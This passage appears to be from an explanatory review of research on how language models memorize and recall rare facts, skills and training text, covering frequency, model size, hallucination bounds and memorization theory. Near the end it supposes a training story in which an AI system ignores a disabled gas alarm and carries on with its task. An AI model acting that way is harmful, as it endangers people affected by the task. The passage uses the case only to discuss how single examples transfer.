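Most experiments on capacity use invented facts, but accuracy on real facts also depends on frequency. In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues reported that a model's accuracy on factual questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention the relevant person, place or thing. The same year Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, the question set that Gu and colleagues later used, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They found that models answered reliably from memory only about popular subjects and needed to look up documents for the rest. Small models still show this pattern. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, answers 73% of PopQA questions correctly when the subject and the answer often appear together in Wikipedia, but only 14.9% of the whole set, which consists mostly of rare facts.

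### One formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service looked for each one in bibliographic databases and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Multiplying this score by a rating of relevance gave a quality between 0 and 1. Human reviewers checked 288 references and found that the service had never passed a fabricated one as real. (One of the researchers co-founded the service, so the other four did this check.)

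For the 16 models with a known size and a conventional design, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula predicts these values:

| Parameters | Topic with 100 papers | Topic with 1 million papers |
|---|---|---|
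| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variance in quality, and size alone explains 42%. Within single model families, size and topic explain 74% to 94%, though each family included only three to six models. Other factors also matter, since models of the same size but with different training differed in quality by up to 0.23.

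Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and interference. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the vectors that stand for them overlap. When the network reads out concept i, it picks up a little of all the others:

readout = vᵢ·vᵢ + Σ vᵢ·vⱼ, summed over every other concept j.

The first term is the signal, which they assume grows with the concept's frequency in training. The second is interference. Two random vectors of length 1 in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. A larger model therefore has less interference and can recover a weaker signal. When interference from other concepts prevents a model from recovering a rare fact, its parameters still hold a trace of that fact, whereas in the knapsack argument an ideal learner stores nothing about a fact below the threshold frequency.

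The errors fit this pattern of gradual loss. The service fully verified 72% of the references from Llama 3.1 405B and could not verify 13%. For the 8B version, the figures were 30% and 42%. Many of the remaining references were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year or the venue. Models at the bottom of the range produced templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years, and Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in all 24 topics.

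The weak point is S, because topic size combines two effects. A field with ten times as many papers probably mentions its classic works more often, but also has ten times as many papers to remember. According to the fitted formula, a model needs only about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic a tenth the size (10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2). Gu and colleagues found that a model must be six or seven times as large to learn facts that are ten times rarer. The two results are compatible if individual papers in a field ten times larger appear only somewhat more often in the training data. The models also chose which references to list, so they could favour the ones they recalled best.

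Citation counts give cleaner evidence, since they vary within a topic. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled less-cited papers. It is uncertain how far increasing model size can extend this recall. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far outside the range of the data.

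### Timing, wording and earlier exposure

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted exposures more directly in *LMEnt*. They trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and other things that each passage mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They could then count the passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer. This count predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views did, and better than mentions of the subject or the answer alone.

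They tested the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had gained or lost. Both learning and forgetting increased with how often a fact appeared. The model forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times between two tests, and learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times. These counts cover only the period between two tests, so some of the "rare" facts may also have appeared earlier in training.

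Whether the model learned a fact was also related to when the fact appeared in training. At every level of frequency, the model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though the learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, was then at its lowest. One possible reason is that models get better at memorizing as they train, as Nguyen and colleagues found with random sequences. The best period also differed by type of fact, and was earlier for people's religions than for countries. Among facts with more than ten mentions, the model did slightly better on those whose subject and answer were more often named explicitly in the text. These are all correlations, because nobody moved or reworded the passages to test the effect.

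Increasing the size of the LMEnt models mainly helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and made little difference for rarer facts. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models recall less-cited papers. But the largest LMEnt model is only about six times the size of the smallest, and all of them may be too small to learn the rarest facts.

Frequency in pretraining may also affect what a model can learn afterwards. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued pretraining three models on 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places, some common in the original data and some rare. The pages were newer versions of ones in an open pretraining dataset, so the style was familiar but some facts were new. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked ten questions about each person or place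 and counted that person or place as learned if the model's average score reached 60%.

The loss fell steadily, but the models' knowledge did not rise as it fell. The models repeatedly learned and then forgot facts about the common people and places. They learned few facts about the rare ones, usually only briefly, and never learned several of them. In a run of 100 passes over only the main pages, knowledge peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

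The documents contained the information. OLMo 7B averaged 61% on rare people and places when the researchers gave it the right page with each question, compared with 42% at the best point of the continued training. However, the contrast between rare and common is less clear than the 60% cut-off suggests. At that best point, OLMo's average score had risen by 9 percentage points for the rare group and 7 for the common one, and the two Llama models also gained about equally on both groups. The rare group started lower, so a similar gain lifted fewer of its members above the cut-off. All the training used adapters, so the results may not apply to training that changes every parameter.

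### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

Some of the facts a model fails to produce are still in its parameters. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gave early evidence of this by testing Llama 3 8B on facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The model's most probable answer was right 17.2% of the time, but the right answer was among its top five 57.9% of the time. Some of the improvement is due to chance, since five guesses succeed more often than one.

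Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave a precise definition of hidden knowledge. They take a question, a set of right and wrong answers, and some method of scoring answers with the model. Knowledge is then

K = the share of pairs (right answer, wrong answer) in which the right answer scores higher.

An external method may use only the model's output probabilities to score answers, while an internal method may also use its activations. For a question with one right answer and four wrong ones, external knowledge is 0.5 if the output probabilities rank the right answer above two of the wrong ones. Internal knowledge is 1 if a score computed from the activations ranks the right answer above all four. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds the best external score.

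The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a simple classifier on separate questions to predict from a model's activations whether an answer was right. Internal knowledge, measured with this classifier, exceeded external knowledge by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

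Hidden knowledge of a fact can be partial. Picking the right spouse from 1,000 candidates takes at most 10 bits of information, while naming one person out of 8 billion takes about 33. A model could have kept enough about a rare fact to recognize the answer but not enough to generate it, as one would expect from lossy storage.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied how common each kind of failure is in larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis first play?" and "Which band first played at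 the Boardwalk?").

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Smaller models had encoded fewer of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

The researchers then compared the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

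| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Part of the difference between the two rows follows from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently. It would appear to encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. With a 95% chance, the figures would be 99.8% and 81%. A moderate difference in the chance of passing between rare and popular facts can therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall. Real tests of the same fact are not independent, so this arithmetic doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

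The effect of reasoning is better evidence that many facts are stored but hard to recall. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. None of the questions needed several steps of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.

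A developer's settings can also keep a model from stating a rare fact it has learned. Many systems generate text only from the most probable tokens, and the tokens needed to state a rare fact correctly may fall below the cut-off (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*).

These results don't mean that large models have stored nearly everything. Even a little-viewed Wikipedia page is well organized, developers probably include it in training, and other websites may repeat its contents. A fact that one obscure site mentions once is much rarer than the facts on such a page.

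### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

Extra capacity cannot help a model learn the facts that are missing from its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to derive a minimum rate of hallucination, meaning plausible false statements, for a model with only pretraining.

The argument starts with an estimate of how much is missing, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a dataset contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Chen, Dora and Emil. Three of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so Turing's method gives about a 30% chance that the next statement from the same source will concern someone new. The model may have memorized Chen's, Dora's and Emil's birthdays perfectly. They matter to the argument because a dataset that mentions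 many people only once has probably missed many others.

The model can only guess about a person who was not in its training data. Pretraining also pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true or occur in the data. If texts about such people usually give a date, a calibrated model will usually give one too, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

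The theorem for arbitrary facts holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose there are 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people who appear once. Then s is 0.2, the second term is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. With a million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues usually leave out the correction terms and say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

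The proof assumes error-free training data, one way of writing each fact, test questions drawn from the same distribution as the training statements, and answers that follow no pattern. Birthdays nearly meet the last assumption. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the later version of the argument, contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all appear repeatedly and which models rarely get wrong. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the prediction by generating training data with different shares of facts that appear once, and found that hallucination increased with that share.

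The minimum applies to pretrained models and need not hold after post-training. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. Developers can train a model to behave more like that program, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for admitting uncertainty.

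The bound does not depend on model size. A small model should do worse than the minimum, because it also fails on facts that appeared several times but less often than its threshold frequency.

### Rare skills in the OLMo experiment

Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, but examples of a skill share a rule, so a model might learn the skill even if it sees each example only once. Huang and colleagues tested this with the two invented tasks they inserted into the training of OLMo models.

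The experiment used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a value from 0 to 99 that the model never saw. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by a third that showed whether the first value was smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant true. In the addition task, the third token was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two values, with any hundreds dropped. For values of 70 and 45, it was the token with value 15.

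Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. The researchers placed examples at the start of ordinary training passages, at rates from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, about 5,000 examples appeared over roughly 50,000 batches, an average of one per training pair. The researchers trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text.

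Larger models learned both comparison and addition at lower frequencies than smaller models did, but addition was harder. Only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones. When the researchers examined how models of different sizes represented the tasks, they used a frequency about 3,000 times higher for addition than for comparison.

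They also checked that a successful model had learned a rule rather than a list of answers. In the comparison task, the model's activations arranged the 100 tokens in order along a single direction. When they replaced one token's position along this direction with another's, the answer changed as the rule predicted in 96% of cases. When comparison examples were equally frequent, larger models developed this ordering sooner.

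### Separating lack of room from interference

A small model may fail at a rare task because it lacks room or because other data interferes. Huang and colleagues first ruled out unlearnable tasks and too little training as causes in their simplified network. Networks of every size could learn every task, and training for up to ten times as long did not reduce the loss further. The failures therefore came from competition within the mixture.

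Under the utility rule, a network keeps a rare feature long term only if the feature's utility (its frequency times its strength) is higher than that of the weakest common feature the network has kept. Otherwise, the network may learn the rare feature temporarily, but later training on common tasks will replace it.

To show how quickly interference erases a rare example, the researchers analysed one neuron shared by a common and a rare task. The angle θ measures how far the neuron has turned from the direction that suits the common task towards the one that suits the rare task. A rare example increases the angle, and each common example then reduces it. For small angles, after G common examples,

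θ after G examples ≈ (1 − 2η)^G × θ at the start,

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, about 82% of the angle remains after 10 common examples, 13% after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000. With a second neuron, one can serve each task, and the rare task's neuron stays close to where it was.

This decay explains why models learned less in the spacing test, when the same number of rare examples came at longer intervals. In the OLMo models, the researchers measured interference as the cosine similarity between the update from ordinary text and the update that would help the comparison task. A similarity of 0 means the two updates are unrelated. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from batch to batch, and less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

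The spacing test shows that interference matters, but not how much of a small model's failure would remain without it. Interference and lack of room are also linked, because in the theory extra room helps reduce interference. The researchers did not test very large models, or models trained for much longer than usual for their size. They suggest that showing a model more examples of a rare task may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger.

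### Why a rule can cost less than its cases

The two invented tasks are simple enough that we can count the bits they require. Storing the comparison task as a list of 10,000 unrelated true-or-false answers would take 10,000 bits. A model could instead store the order of the 100 tokens and work out every answer from it. There are 100! possible orders, so this takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits.

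| Task | Bits for a list of answers | Bits for the tokens' values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 10,000 | 525 | 19 |
| Addition | 66,400 | 525 | 127 |

For addition, each answer is one of 100 tokens and takes 6.64 bits, so the list is longer, but the token values take no more space than before. The model also needs a procedure for comparing or adding the values, which the table leaves out. The model may be able to reuse part of what it learned about ordinary numbers.

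This saving changes which content is worth storing. Let p be the frequency of each pair. If the model stores the pairs as a list, each bit reduces the loss in proportion to p. If it stores the order instead, 525 bits improve the prediction of all 10,000 pairs, so each bit reduces the loss in proportion to about 19p. By the knapsack argument, a rule can therefore be worth storing even when each of its cases is 19 times too rare to be worth storing separately. Examples of the same rule also reinforce each other during training. At the lowest frequency in the OLMo experiment, a typical pair appeared once, but examples of the rule appeared about 5,000 times.

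A model that needs only a few comparison answers could store them as a list, using fewer bits than the order of all the tokens takes. For example, 200 answers would take 200 bits. If a rare skill has few examples, the model may therefore just memorize a few answers.

Counting bits describes what an ideal learner would do, but real training can fall short. Learning addition would save more bits than learning comparison, but addition was harder for the OLMo models to learn. A short rule can be hard to find through small adjustments to the parameters, especially when its examples are rare and other text interferes.

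Many real skills also combine a general rule with facts that can't be derived from it. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which openly available models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt described the relevant signs. A model can practise the general method of diagnosis on every common disease in its training data. But the signs of a particular rare disease are closer to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and the model probably has to learn them from the few texts that mention that disease.

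## Why are some examples memorized after appearing only once?

Neural networks retain some examples that appear only once in their training data, which is surprising if their limited capacity goes to common content first. Research on classifiers, which assign a label to each input, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, produced a proof that in some conditions the most accurate learner has to retain such examples. Classifiers often gave the right label to 95% to 100% of their training examples but to only 50% to 80% of new ones. They also reproduced the wrong labels that people had given some photographs, which they could not have worked out from a general rule. The most accurate networks did this too, although standard theory treated it as a fault that good training should prevent.

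### Useful rare cases look like useless ones

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained this memorization by modelling each class as a mixture of a few common subpopulations and a long tail of rare ones. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species, close up, in foliage or in the sky, and most of these combinations are rare. A learner may be unable to label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one member.

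In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations supply only one example, called a singleton. If a singleton's subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, more of its members will probably appear in future data, and memorizing the singleton's label lowers the overall error by about 1/n. But a singleton may be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that it will never appear again, and then memorizing the label gains nothing.

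A learner cannot distinguish useful labels from useless ones when each appears only once. Ignoring all singletons avoids storing the useless labels but also loses the useful ones, which together apply to a substantial share of future cases in a long-tailed distribution. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorize both kinds.

The same reasoning explains why a learner should memorize some wrong labels. When a photograph is the only training example from its subpopulation, its label is usually the best evidence available, so the learner should memorize it even though it will sometimes be wrong. If a mislabelled photograph instead belongs to a well-represented subpopulation, the learner can infer the right label from the other members, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm.

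Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that work in this tradition does not distinguish unusual but valid examples from plain errors. They describe tests that may separate the two. For instance, separately trained models tend to agree more about a valid rare example than about an outlier. If such tests work well, a learner could avoid some useless memorization. Feldman's argument covers what a learner can tell from how often something appears.

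### The price of not memorizing

Feldman defines the memorization of example i's label as a difference between two probabilities:

memorization of i = P(correct on i, after training with i) − P(correct on i, after training without i)

"Correct" here means matching the label in the training data, even if that label is wrong. If networks label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training data and 10% when it was not, the photograph's memorization score is the difference, 0.85. A typical photograph scores near zero, because networks can predict its label from the other examples.

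The theorem concerns a simplified problem in which N unrelated items stand for the subpopulations, and the learner does not know in advance how frequent any particular item is. For singletons,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong.

The price of each wrong singleton is

τ₁ = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is an item's frequency and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance that an item appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α × (1 − α)^(n−1). So τ₁ is the frequency one should expect an item to have, given that it appeared once.

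In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and n = 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and the expected frequency of an item that appears once, τ₁, is about 0.47/n. The rarest item has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so memorizing a typical singleton improves accuracy considerably more than memorizing the rarest item.

Suppose there are ten equally common labels. If 17% of training examples are singletons, meaning items that appear only once, Turing's method estimates that about 17% of future examples will involve items absent from training. Every learner has to guess on those and gets nine in ten wrong, so the lowest possible error is about 15%. A learner that also guesses on the singletons adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error.

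Ignoring singletons increases error by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail. If every item were either much more common than 1/n or much rarer, τ₁ would be negligible and the increase would be close to zero. Labelling errors also make the increase smaller, by a factor that reflects how much more likely the observed label is than the alternatives.

Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so memorizing one helps only if the effect carries over to similar photographs. Feldman calls this carry-over "coupling" and has to assume it happens. The assumption is plausible for methods that label an input by its nearest neighbours, and Feldman argues that deep networks probably behave similarly.

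Feldman cites differentially private training as supporting evidence. This method limits how much any single example can influence the model, which prevents the model from memorizing individual labels. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. But private training also adds random noise, so lost memorization may not explain the whole drop.

### A test on image classifiers

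Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory more directly. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and gave each network a random 70% of the data. For any photograph, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it. This avoided leaving out each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 images if repeated enough to measure the effect.

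About 32% of the training photographs had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized photographs therefore helped accuracy somewhat more than average, even though they included outliers and labelling errors.

The theory also predicts that some new cases will depend on a single memorized example. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training photograph had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a test photograph by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, which included 1,462 different test photographs. Of these test photographs, 1,298 were paired with only one training photograph. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. This is good evidence that memorizing one example can help with another.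 The affected photographs were only 2.9% of the test set, though the thresholds would have missed weaker effects.

Memorization played a much smaller role for handwritten digits, which vary little and have many examples per class. The long-tail theory predicts this too, since such data contain few rare subpopulations.

### Word-for-word recall in language models

A label contains only a few bits of information, while a passage of text may contain hundreds. Studies of language models usually test whether a model can continue a training passage exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-Neo models, given the beginning of a training passage, would reproduce the next 50 tokens. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of exact matches by 19 percentage points. The share also rose roughly in proportion to the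 logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data.

General ability explains little of this. GPT-2 XL, which had learned from a different collection of web text, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. (The sample deliberately contained many repeated passages, so these figures do not describe the training data as a whole.)

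The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, so a short prompt can make stored text look absent. But Carlini and colleagues concluded that models of this size rarely memorize text that appears just once. The infrequent passages that the largest model completed tended to be easy to continue.

Exact completion of a passage does not prove that a model memorized a particular document, especially when the passage is easy to predict. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested 1,000 passages that a language model could complete. The researchers removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model of the same design, which still completed a significant fraction of the passages. The new model may have used general patterns or learned from slightly different versions that remained in the data.

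The training method also matters. *Apertus* (2025), which introduced a family of open models, inserted passages from old books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. It trained the models with goldfish loss, a modified loss that skips some of the tokens in each passage, so the models never get a training signal for the complete text. Neither the 8-billion-parameter model nor the 70-billion one reproduced the passages at any of these frequencies. The test measured only overlap with the original wording, so the models may still have learned what the passages were about.

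### Recitation and recollection

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) asked why models need many copies to memorize some passages but not others. They divided the passages memorized by the Pythia models into recited passages, which have more than five exact copies in the training data, and recollected passages, which have one to five. They compared these with passages that had similar numbers of copies but that the final model could not complete.

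Their method breaks down the effect of each update on a passage's loss:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity measures how much the passage's loss changes when the parameters change. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the update lowers the loss on the passage. The researchers calculated both at saved points in training by adding the passages to a batch of ordinary data and simulating an update.

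In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment between a passage and its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, around 0.25 for recollected ones and around 0.18 for the comparison groups. Updates from other training text tended to raise the loss on recited passages, and this effect grew during training, but they had little effect on recollected passages on average. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training keeps overwriting recited text, so more copies are needed to repair it, while recollected text lies in directions that other training mostly doesn't change.

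This can't be the full explanation, because other text also had little effect on the rare passages that the model failed to memorize. The difference was that the memorized passages' own updates had a stronger effect.

The timing also casts doubt on whether the recollected passages were memorized. Their average loss fell below that of the comparison groups by about step 1,000, when less than 1% of training was complete. If a passage has five copies at random points in training, the chance that any of them falls in the first 1% is only about 5%, so most of these passages had probably not yet appeared in their exact wording. Some may be predictable, and others may have close variants in the data, which a count of exact copies misses. The recollected group probably contains some true memories of rare text, but the experiment, which used 32 passages per group, does not show how many.

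### What models reproduce unprompted

Prompting a model with text copied from a training document tests what the model can reproduce. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also measured what models reproduce without such a prompt. They tested three models with fully public training data: Comma, a version of Comma trained further on Danish text, and OLMo 3 32B. They generated 10,000 outputs for each setting and searched the training data for matches. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

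| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| New sentence close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The long matches in unprompted outputs were mostly text with many copies, such as licences, code and standard notices, but some came from passages that occur only once. When Barmina and colleagues counted only those passages, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs still contained a long match, compared with 5.1% when they prompted it with the beginnings of training documents.

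A 7-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens can thus reproduce long passages that appear only once in its data. However, a unique passage can still follow a template. If newspaper notices differ only in names and dates, for example, the model may have seen most of the wording many times. The study also covered only models without post-training, which may change how much text they reproduce.

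### Are typical or unusual examples memorized first?

If every example appears exactly once, frequency can't determine which ones a model memorizes. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more deduplicated English text than it could store. Passages with rarer words tended to be more memorized. Of the twenty most memorized passages, seventeen contained text in other languages that had slipped into the data. The model could reproduce an entire Japanese hostel advertisement from its first token.

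Image generators seem to do the opposite and memorize typical examples first. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They first used 20,000 artificial strings, all different, and controlled how often each part appeared across the strings. The models reproduced strings made of common parts earlier in training than strings made of rare ones. A model then trained on 10,000 photographs of celebrities also reproduced faces with common combinations of features first. Before it began to copy whole images, it generated common features too often.

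The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues counted the bits a model holds about a passage beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when a model first produced a complete training example. Suppose general patterns leave 20 bits of a typical example unexplained and 300 bits of an unusual one. The model can reproduce the typical example exactly sooner, because it needs to store only 20 more bits. If it stores both, the unusual example contributes far more memorized information.

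The diffusion study's measure of memorization may also favour typical examples. A model that generates common features more often is more likely to produce a typical training image in any sample of its output. The researchers leave open whether next-token models behave the same way.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed the loss function instead of the data. They combined the usual loss with a second one that puts more pressure on the model to be confident about the correct next token. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the second loss. They then measured the loss on the endings of ordinary training passages, given their beginnings:

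| Frequency of the passage's tokens | α = 0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32.4 | 27.2 |
| Middle | 31.9 | 26.6 |
| Rare | 36.8 | 29.7 |

Rare passages started with the highest loss and improved the most, but remained the hardest to predict. Loss also fell on passages that occurred only once. So the training objective can change how well a model predicts rare text even when the data stay the same. The table is weaker evidence about memorization, because unusual words are hard to predict whether or not a model has seen the passage. Loss also did not fall steadily as frequency rose, since it was slightly lower on middle-frequency passages than on high-frequency ones.

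### When there is no room for everything

Feldman's theorem compares a learner with the best possible learner of any size, which has room for every label. Labels take little space. In the Zipf example, each of the 8,500 singletons has ten possible labels, so storing the labels takes about 28,000 bits. The labels of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs take about 13 million bits, and image classifiers commonly have tens of millions of parameters. But a language model has far too little capacity to store most of its training passages.

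When space is limited, Feldman's formula gives the same order of priority as the knapsack argument. An item that appears ten times in the Zipf example has an expected frequency of about 9/n, so its label is worth about nineteen times as much as a singleton's. If both labels take the same space, the singleton's should be dropped, which lowers expected accuracy by τ₁. The theorem therefore describes how much accuracy a small model loses by not memorizing rare cases, but gives no reason to expect that it will memorize them.

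Much of the evidence fits this combined account. ImageNet networks have ample capacity and memorize about a third of their training examples. Larger language models recall more of their training data than smaller ones, and language models usually don't memorize text word for word if it appears only once.

The Japanese advertisement fits less well, because an ideal learner short of space would not store something that helps predict almost nothing else in an English dataset. But training adjusts the parameters after every batch, without working out the most valuable use of each bit, and a passage full of surprising tokens produces a large adjustment. Few other passages contain those tokens, so few later updates would undo the change. This explanation is consistent with the weak interference that Eichin and colleagues found for rare passages, but nobody has tested it directly on the advertisement.

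A model with limited capacity can still memorize some passages that appeared only once, because even a tiny share of the training text can include many of them. Capacity limits how many the model retains. Which ones it retains depends largely on how predictable they are, how much the model changes when it trains on them, and how much later training interferes.

### Recalling a safety example and acting on it

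Suppose the training data contain a single story in which an AI system is reorganizing a factory's schedule, notices that someone has disabled a gas alarm, and stops to report it. A model might be able to recite this story from its opening lines, but that wouldn't show whether it would stop to report a disabled smoke detector while doing a different job.

For a memorized story to help in a new situation, the model has to treat the two situations as alike, which Feldman calls coupling. Feldman and Zhang found this transfer between photographs, mostly ones that looked similar. The studies of language models tested whether models could reproduce or predict training text, so they provide no comparable evidence that one memorized story changes what a model does in a new situation. Even recall depended heavily on the prompt, and everyday sentences rarely led models to reproduce long stretches of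 training text.

Conversely, a model may lose the story's wording but still behave as the story recommends, because thousands of other documents describe people who report hazards. As with "smote", a unique example is most likely to be lost when it contradicts the common pattern.

Memorizing examples that appear only once would not reliably favour good ones. If the only story about a disabled alarm showed an AI system ignoring the problem and carrying on, a learner that judged by frequency alone would have as much reason to memorize it as a story with a good response. Developers who rely on a single example therefore need to check that it is correct, then test the model in new situations that call for the same response.

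## What happens to minority opinions and norms?

A model will often state a rare fact it has learned when someone asks the right question, but it may never express a rare opinion it has learned, because it can answer the same question with other opinions.

Several religious traditions have taught that it is wrong to charge interest on a loan, but most financial advice in English ignores this norm. A model may not know that the norm exists or who follows it. It may know this but be unable to apply the norm when someone who follows it asks how to buy a house. Or it may know the norm and be able to apply it, but still never mention it when a person simply asks whether to lend a brother money at 5%.

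Researchers test whether a model knows a norm by asking factual questions, as they do for any rare fact. To test whether it can speak from a view, they ask it to answer as a member of some group and compare its answers with that group's survey responses. They can also ask an open question many times, without naming a group, and measure the proportion of answers that express each view. This is the view's default share, and it can be zero even if the model passes the other two tests.

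### Early tests against opinion surveys

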